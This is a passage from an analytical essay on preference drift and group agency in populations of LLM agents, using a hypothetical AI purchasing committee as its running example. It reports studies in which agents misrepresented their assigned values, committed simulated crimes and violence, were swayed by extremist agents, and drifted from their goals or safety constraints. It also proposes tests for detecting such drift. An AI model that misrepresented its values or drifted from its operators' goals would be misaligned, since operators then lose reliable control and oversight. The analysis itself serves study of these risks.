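Other features of the design may have affected the population's final values. Conversations about crop prices and unemployment benefits bring up economic security, which could make agents seem more survival-oriented than they would in a discussion of art. Agents instructed to be persuasive also had 3.3 to 5 times the comparison group's odds of misrepresenting their assigned values. In a smaller test with 82 agents, removing the demographic details raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to 71%. Its drift rate also rose to 3.7%, though this represents only three agents.

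These agents expressed opinions in pairs and made no joint decisions, so the results don't show a change in collective preference. They illustrate why the operator of a purchasing committee should check that each role has taken effect before measuring whether it lasts. If the quality agent voted by price from the first week, comparing its later votes with its early ones would show no change, even though it had not adopted its role.

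### How a few members move the rest

Interaction can also give a group a leaning that none of its members seems to have. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, first posted in 2024. They used a letter-matching game like the one in the later study of memory length and consensus, but paired the agents at random. Groups of 24 agents, each remembering its last five interactions, settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds.

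In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which was not significantly different from half. They chose it 48.7% of the time in the second and 56.3% in the third. The bias toward M came from how agents responded to failed matches. An agent that failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. As more agents chose M, choosing it became more likely to produce a match, and the group usually settled on it.

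Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias can arise without individual bias. More precisely, individual agents show bias only once they have a history, so a researcher who interviewed these agents with empty contexts would miss it.

The researchers then tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn a settled choice. They started with a group that had only ever used one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the starting letter. One Llama 3.1 group abandoned its weaker letter without any committed agents, so a long record of agreement doesn't guarantee stability.

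An agent that switches to a new letter may not have changed its preference. The agents earned points for matching their partners, so an agent that follows a new majority is still pursuing the same goal. On the purchasing committee, agent 3 might switch its vote to B because it expects the others to vote for B and wants to avoid a delay, even though it still thinks C is best.

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed up to ten extremists in a network of 104 agents. The extremists argued for a position and were told never to change their views. The ordinary agents read what reached them through the network, rated their own attitudes on seven-point scales and kept a diary. Each run ended after five rounds, or earlier if the ratings had almost stopped changing.

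In an election scenario with five extremists, the average rating moved towards the extremists' position by 2.8 to 2.9 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 0.9 points from where it had started, but it had not resisted from the beginning:

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, all agents | 2.53 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
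| Shift, ordinary agents only | 2.46 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Stopping after one round would have suggested that all four models responded in much the same way. Most of Claude's shift didn't last, so it doesn't count as drift. The runs with the other three models ended after two rounds because their ratings had settled, so it is unknown whether they would have reverted later.

The number of extremists seemed to make almost no difference to how far ordinary agents moved. In a financial-crisis scenario using DeepSeek, ordinary agents moved by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. Chen and colleagues measure ordinary agents separately because extremists raise the group's average just by being part of it, by 0.33 points when there are ten.

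One extremist may be enough to cause the shift, since its message can spread through the whole network. But the flat pattern would also appear if the extremists had little to do with the shift. The researchers compared the final ratings with a survey taken before any interaction, so the difference includes the effect of several rounds of reading and writing about a financial crisis. Without a comparison group that went through the same rounds with no extremists, the result doesn't establish that one extremist can shift the ratings of a hundred agents.

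The researchers did make this comparison in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the extremists always refused to cooperate. With GPT-5.5, the overall cooperation rate fell from 95.4% without extremists to 83.0% with them. The five extremists among the 104 agents directly account for roughly five points of that fall, and the rest came from ordinary agents cooperating less. In the exchanges the paper describes, ordinary agents that had met an extremist became wary and stopped cooperating with it. Their behaviour changed, but this was a reasonable response to what they had learned about a particular opponent.

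### One model among others

The mixed town in Emergence World tested a broader kind of influence. It had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model committed a crime there and in its own town, as a share of all its actions:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
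| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The researchers call this pattern "normative drift" and argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the society around it. Only Grok's figure changed much, and a plausible explanation is the behaviour of the agents around it. A Grok agent among nine other violent agents may often hit back, and it would have less reason to do so among calmer neighbours. Its conduct would then depend on its neighbours even if its values stayed the same.

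Other differences could have contributed. The Grok town died out within four days, so its rate covers only the early part of a run. Grok also filled all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles over the same first few days, in several runs of each town.

The evidence that badly behaved neighbours led Claude agents to commit crimes is much weaker. Claude's crime rate in the mixed town comes from three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks that others avoid. The same role led to no crimes in the Claude town, but three crimes in a single run are too few to show that the neighbours caused the difference.

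The number of crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the population may have developed some restraint. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. Only three agents survived, and the two Claude agents appear to have been among them, so at least one of Flora and Mira must have died. A simpler explanation is therefore that deaths made the town more peaceful, which could have happened without any survivor changing its behaviour. Plotting each agent's crimes for every day it was alive would help distinguish these explanations.

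The same caution applies to the purchasing committee. If agent 3 crashes and nobody replaces it, the committee's orders may change even if agents 1 and 2 vote as before.

### Days, turns and conversations

These studies measure time in different units, which makes it hard to compare how stable their groups were:

| Study | Agents in a run | Length | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
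| Emergence World | 10 | 15 days | Survival, votes, crimes and other behaviour |
| MicroVerse | 25 | 40 or up to 300 turns | Survival and edits to profiles |
| Discussions of values | 1,238 | About six conversations per agent | Values that an AI judge inferred from conversations |
| Extremist members | 104 | Up to five rounds | Stated attitudes and cooperation |
| Letter-matching game | Usually 24 | About 15 rounds to settle, up to 30 to tip most models | Choices of letter |

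Fifteen days is a long run for an experiment, but the purchasing committee would place only two or three weekly orders in that time. If both Claude agents in the mixed town lived to the end, though, each took about 270 actions a day, far more than a weekly committee would need. If drift comes from rewriting memory, the number of rewrites matters more than the number of days or actions. By that measure, six conversations with a summary after each would correspond to about six weeks for a committee that summarises its minutes weekly.

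Instance turnover should be counted separately, and these runs had very little of it. No town in Emergence World gained a new member. The mixed town came closest when it voted to create an agent called Lux. The town hall's records listed the proposal as implemented, and the survivors spent several days preparing a welcome, but Lux never appeared. This is a small example of a false record influencing a group's behaviour, but it is not evidence of what happens when a new model takes over an existing agent's role.

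These results can't show how fast preferences drift in deployed systems. The simulations may exaggerate change because their instructions encourage conflict. In Emergence World, one role required an agent to "manufacture productive conflict", and the general instructions listed punching among the ways to gain influence, while warning that violence was a crime. MicroVerse's characters included a raider and a poisoner. A purchasing agent with a narrow task and a human supervisor has less reason to misbehave. But the simulations could also underestimate change, since a deployed system may run for much longer, face deliberate attacks and switch to new model versions. It is unclear which error is larger.

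The simulations also had no operator who could authorise a new goal partway through. The towns in Emergence World could change their own rules, so even a complete reversal of policy there might not have been drift.

An operator can get more relevant evidence without waiting a year. The purchasing committee could work through a year of past prices and delivery records as fast as its models can respond, with a compaction every simulated week and a new instance every simulated month. Running 20 copies would show how often its choices change under those conditions. The simulation still would not include real suppliers' reactions to the committee's orders, such as supplier B cutting its price after losing several contracts.

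## Is a group with drifting preferences still one agent?

If we say the purchasing committee changed its mind when it ordered from A in week 10 and from B in week 20, we assume that the same decision-maker existed in both weeks. A ranking can predict a committee's joint choices even if nothing unites its members, so a collective preference doesn't show that the committee is a single agent. Philosophers disagree about what would unite the members, and so about whether the same agent still exists after a lasting change of preference.

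### Groups that correct themselves

On the best-known account, from Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*, a group is an agent if it has states that work like beliefs and desires and can act on them. The members don't need to share those beliefs or desires. *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan 2017) quotes List and Pettit as saying that a rational group has "a single set of desires" and "a single set of beliefs".

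A group's attitudes must therefore be coherent enough to act on, and the discursive dilemma shows that ordinary voting can't guarantee this. Pettit argues that groups become coherent by noticing and correcting their own inconsistencies. He and List describe one method, the straw vote. When a new verdict conflicts with earlier ones, the members list the changes that would restore consistency and vote on which to make.

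The purchasing committee could try this after accepting *Growth* and *Need* but rejecting *Second*. It can repair the record by accepting *Second*, rejecting *Need* or rejecting *Growth*. These repairs match the opinions of agents 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the first vote will probably split three ways. Suppose that agent 1's second choice is to reject *Need*, agent 2's is to reject *Growth* and agent 3's is to accept *Second*. Majorities then prefer accepting *Second* to rejecting *Need*, rejecting *Need* to rejecting *Growth*, and rejecting *Growth* to accepting *Second*. Flanagan points out that straw votes can run into cycles like this. The chair could break the deadlock, but then one member would decide how to correct the record for everyone.

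This account allows a group's preferences to change over time as long as they remain coherent. If the charter still lists the cost of a late delivery as €60 but the committee orders as if it cost nothing, the committee has an inconsistency to find and repair. If compaction had removed the figure from every record, the committee would be a coherent agent with a new preference. Losing information completely can therefore do less damage to a group's agency than losing only part of it.

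A group agent can also survive the replacement of all its members. Pettit (2023) counts the bodies that govern societies and represent them internationally as group agents, and these bodies routinely outlast everyone who works in them.

Until a group has a way to correct itself, it doesn't seem to be an agent, so it's unclear how it could decide to adopt a procedure for correcting itself. For AI committees, the operator can solve this in practice by building the procedure in. But if the operator then reads the minutes every week and removes the contradictions, the records will be coherent even though the committee hasn't corrected anything.

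Lara Buchak and Pettit have asked what reasons a group has to be coherent. Every check the purchasing committee makes for contradictions uses tokens and delays an order. The committee has good reason to check for contradictions that a broker could exploit for €40, but much less reason to reconcile two old remarks about packaging that no future order depends on. If a group's reasons for coherence come from its goals in this way, it can be a perfectly good agent while leaving some contradictions unresolved.

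### A point of view that has to be achieved

The philosopher Carol Rovane argues that an agent exists wherever deliberation achieves a unified point of view, so one agent might occupy only part of a human life and another might span several people. List and Pettit, by contrast, assume that each person remains an agent whatever group they join, and recommend organising each group so that the group doesn't dominate its members. Rovane distinguishes genuine group agency from arrangements like this, in which the members remain separate agents.

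Her view fits AI agents more easily than people because an instance may exist for a single task and have no other projects to give up. Three instances that weigh every relevant consideration together could form one agent. An instance that keeps switching between unrelated aims might not be an agent at all.

It also suggests a way to compare the committees of week 10 and week 20. If the later committee treats the earlier one's commitments as its own, either keeping them or working out why it should not, it continues the same point of view, even if it ends up preferring B. If it reads the old minutes as it would read a competitor's, it is probably a different agent. On the time-slice view, reading them that way is rational, so a group can lose this kind of unity without being irrational.

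### The objection that group agency is non-rational

Flanagan draws a different lesson from the theorems about group judgment. He reconstructs List and Pettit's argument like this:

1. If all the group intentions that people identify are rational, then some of them don't follow from the members' attitudes by a rule.
2. All the group intentions that people identify are rational.
3. Therefore, some of them don't follow from the members' attitudes by a rule.

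The first step rests on the theorems, which show that no acceptable rule always combines members' consistent views into consistent group views. But Flanagan thinks it also relies on a hidden and false assumption, that we can identify a group's intention without using such a rule. A person can tell us what they intend, but a group can't, so to find out what a court intends, we have to look at the judges' votes and the rule for combining them. If every identifiable group intention follows from a rule, and such rules sometimes produce contradictions, then some group intentions aren't rational. Flanagan concludes that group agency exists but, unlike individual agency, isn't wholly rational.

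Flanagan's evidence is how people talk about existing groups. When a court's majorities contradict each other, the judges don't hold a further vote on which verdict to revise, but everyone still says that the court decided. List and Pettit could reply that groups can hold such a vote even if courts don't. Flanagan accepts that an intention repaired by straw vote would presumably be rational, and an operator can require a committee of AI agents to hold one. List and Pettit could also weaken the second step. In a passage Flanagan quotes, they say that we regard a group as an agent when we think something is wrong if its attitudes are inconsistent. A court that contradicts itself can meet that standard, provided people regard the contradiction as a mistake.

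Giving the committee a spokesman doesn't answer Flanagan's point about testimony. Agent 1 can write "we prefer A", but this is one instance's output, and we need to know the committee's rules to tell whether agent 1 speaks for the others. A better reply is that we can identify a group's aims without testimony or the voting rule, by changing the group's circumstances and seeing what it does.

### Prediction as the test

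In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) consider a group a collective agent to the extent that treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals that none of the systems has, so they don't require members to share intentions or think of themselves as a group.

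They make the idea precise with causal abstraction, a test of whether a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. A researcher makes a change in the detailed model, runs it, and translates the outcome into the simple model's terms. Then the researcher translates the change first and runs the simple model instead. The abstraction is valid if both routes always give the same answer:

$$P_{\text{detailed},\,y}\bigl(\tau(V)\bigr) = P_{\text{simple},\,\omega(y)}\bigl(V^*\bigr)$$

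Here $y$ is the change, $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models, $\tau$ translates outcomes and $\omega$ translates changes. For the purchasing committee, the detailed model contains three agents and a voting rule, and the simple one contains a single buyer with a ranking. If the change is to remove a supplier, a buyer who ranks A, B, C places the same order as the committee in three of the four cases in the original table, so the committee is only approximately a single buyer.

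A group can have a goal that none of its parts has. In one two-part learning system, an actor chooses whichever action a critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict the true reward of each action. Suppose one action earns a reward 30% of the time and the other 60%. The critic learns these rates, and the actor picks the second action. If someone swaps the rates, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches. Together they behave exactly like one agent that seeks reward, although the actor only follows ratings and the critic only predicts rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a valid abstraction here. This depends on the critic updating its ratings, because otherwise the actor would keep choosing the same action after the rewards changed.

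The account also has to exclude trivial cases, because anything "maximises" a goal that gives every outcome the same value. A non-trivial agent's policy must differ between at least two sets of circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the translation, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its parts have fixed policies that don't respond to changes elsewhere.

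### What the voting rule does to unity

Jørgensen and colleagues applied the test to voting in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens were equations rather than AI agents. Each country chose a level of pollution $q$, and each citizen valued the result at

$$U = a\,q - b\,q^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $Q$ is the total pollution of all five countries and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary between citizens. The researchers lowered citizens' taste for pollution ($a$) by different amounts and calculated how the votes came out. They then modelled each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes how to translate changes in the citizens into a change in their country, and the researchers tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicted the outcome from before the changes.

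| How each country chose | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total value to citizens, with payments that make honest reports worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was partly guaranteed, since adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the assumed form. The median vote result is more informative because the model could have failed to fit.

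The failure under random dictators is harder to interpret. The baseline's error there is nearly four times as large as under the other rules, probably because of the random draw, which no model could predict from the citizens' tastes alone. Every dictator was also perfectly rational. A country can therefore be run by a series of coherent decision-makers without being one agent itself, as can the committee with a rotating chair.

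### When the best-fitting goal changes

These models describe groups that have settled into an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't naturally cover agents that are still changing in response to each other, as agents in a drifting group often are. One can extend the approach by fitting a goal to each period and comparing the results.

Suppose a researcher tries 100 combinations of prices and delivery rates on saved copies of the committee from week 10, and the same 100 on copies from week 20. Three single-buyer models, with invented figures, predict the orders this well:

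| What the single buyer minimises | Week 10 orders predicted | Week 20 orders predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Price, plus €60 for each late delivery | 94% | 58% |
| Price alone | 57% | 93% |
| Price, plus whatever the committee's records say a late delivery costs | 93% | 92% |

The first two rows suggest that the committee's goal changed in between. The third suggests that one agent with one goal lost a piece of information. Both descriptions can be correct, because a change in the ranking of suppliers is preference drift even if a more general aim stayed the same. The third model also predicts that restoring the €60 will bring the committee back to A, which the researcher can check.

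That check matters because one can always invent a goal that covers both periods. "Favour A until week 19 and B afterwards" fits the whole history, but it doesn't indicate what would make the committee change again, so it is nearly as uninformative as a goal that values everything equally.

Suppose instead that the cause was a new model chairing the committee, which gives late deliveries no weight even when shown the €60. The third model would then fail in week 20, and only separate goals would fit. Prediction alone can't settle whether the committee is one agent that changed or two in succession, since both descriptions imply the same orders, but they suggest different treatment of old commitments. If the committee debates the new chair's view, records why it prevailed and renegotiates its promises to A, it looks like one agent that changed on both Pettit's and Rovane's accounts. If the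 orders start going to B and nobody answers for the promises, two agents in succession is a better description. And if no goal predicts either period better than guessing that the last order will repeat, there may never have been a collective agent.

### Present at some time, or present together

A group can also appear to keep its goal because every part of that goal keeps turning up, though never when it has to choose. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call this the temporal gap, a term from Bennett's earlier work. They divide an agent's identity into elements, such as a name, a role and a safety constraint. An element is active when it is present in a form that can affect the next output, for example in the text the model is about to read. Over any stretch of steps, one can ask whether each element was active at some step, or whether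 all of them were active at the same step. If $\Diamond$ means "at some step in the stretch", then

$$\Diamond(p \wedge q) \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$$

but the reverse doesn't hold. If $p$ is active only on even steps and $q$ only on odd ones, any two neighbouring steps contain both, yet no step does. Such an agent could answer separate questions about each element correctly and still fail every task that needs both at once.

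Perrier and Bennett turn this into two scores. Weak persistence is the share of stretches in which every element occurs somewhere, and strong persistence is the share in which they all occur together. Suppose the purchasing committee holds 20 meetings. In 19 of them, the list prices and the cost of late deliveries each appear in agent 1's context at some step, but they appear at the same step in only 12. Agent 1's weak score is 0.95 and its strong score is 0.60.

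Even the strong score can be too high, because the agent may have all the relevant facts in its context at one step but decide at another. If agent 1 clears its old tool results before voting in three of those 12 meetings, it has both facts in its context for only nine of 20 votes. A researcher who cares about the vote should measure that step alone, where the two scores are always equal. A model can also overlook text in its context, so this figure is an upper limit on how often both facts guide its vote. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements.

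Perrier and Bennett write about single agents, but in a group, the elements of a policy can also be split between members. Suppose the committee may not buy from B without a safety certificate. At the moment of the vote, agent 2 has read that the certificate is missing, while agents 1 and 3 have read only the prices. Every element of the committee's policy is active somewhere in the group at the same time, but B still wins by two votes to one. Whether the policy governs the choice depends on the voting rule. If agent 2 had a veto, the policy would govern the choice even if no member ever saw all of it.

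### Stability without unity

A stable preference is weak evidence that a group is one agent. Three instances of one model with the same instructions could buy parts for three unconnected factories and all choose supplier A for a year. Their pooled orders would look like those of one consistent buyer. This consistency would come from their shared weights and instructions, since nothing one instance learned could affect the others. A prompt that says "always order from A" would make the group's choices more stable but make the group less of an agent, because it would keep ordering from A whatever happened to A's prices or deliveries.

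A shared goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, both receive 2 if they both choose 1, and neither receives anything if they differ. If each makes the best reply to the other's choice, they can stay at 0 indefinitely, because an agent that switched alone would receive nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for both. The pair does count as one agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. So two instances with the same weights and goal may or may not form a collective agent, depending on how they reason about each other.

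A change in a group's choices also doesn't show that it has stopped being one agent. When A starts to deliver late three weeks in ten, a united committee should switch to B. It might also revise its goal for good reasons, for example by giving quality more weight after parts fail in use, and then change its contracts to match. A group that never changed under such conditions would be harder to regard as an agent.

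### Disturbing the group

A researcher can tell these cases apart by giving one member false or true information and seeing how the others respond. Watching the group's orders without intervening isn't enough. The table shows the expected responses of four groups that all currently buy from A. The false information is that late deliveries cost nothing, and the true information is that A's deliveries have become much worse.

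| Group | One member receives the false claim | One member receives the true news |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of one model | That copy switches to B, and the others don't react | That copy switches to B, and the others don't react |
| Agents told always to order from A | No change | No change |
| Committee in which only the chair checks claims | The chair corrects the others, but nobody corrects the chair | The order changes if the news reaches the chair |
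| United committee | The others find the error, whichever member has it | The news spreads, and the order changes |

Both kinds of disturbance are necessary because a group that always returns to A after a false claim may be correcting itself or may be unable to change. The researcher should also mislead each member in turn. If the committee recovers except when the chair is misled, the committee's unity may come from the chair, with the other two agents serving as its advisers.

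Recovery can also happen without anyone noticing an error. If the software reloads agent 1's instructions every week, the reload removes a false claim from its context and the next order goes to A. To rule this out, the researcher can wait until the committee has acted on the claim, perhaps by signing a contract with B. A reload wouldn't cancel the contract, but a committee that had found its mistake would try to.

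Perrier and Bennett propose a measure of recovery that one could adapt. Let $d$ be the share of identity elements on which two states differ. After $K$ corrective interventions, recovery is approximately

$$R_K = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d(\text{recovered},\ \text{original})}{d(\text{drifted},\ \text{original})}\right)$$

A committee that has lost two of the four elements of its goal and regains one scores 0.5. Because the measure concerns what is active in the system, the researcher would need to count orders as well. The measure also assumes that somebody intervenes, whereas the useful figure for judging group agency is how much the committee recovers without outside intervention.

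The closest evidence so far concerns single agents. Some successors in the stock-market takeovers recovered from a drifted transcript, but all of them had the right goal in their instructions, so they only had to follow it. A committee would face a harder test if the researcher removed the €60 from agent 1's context and left it only in an old contract that agent 3 had read. Agent 3 would have to notice that agent 1's reasoning had changed, and the committee would have to act on agent 3's objection.
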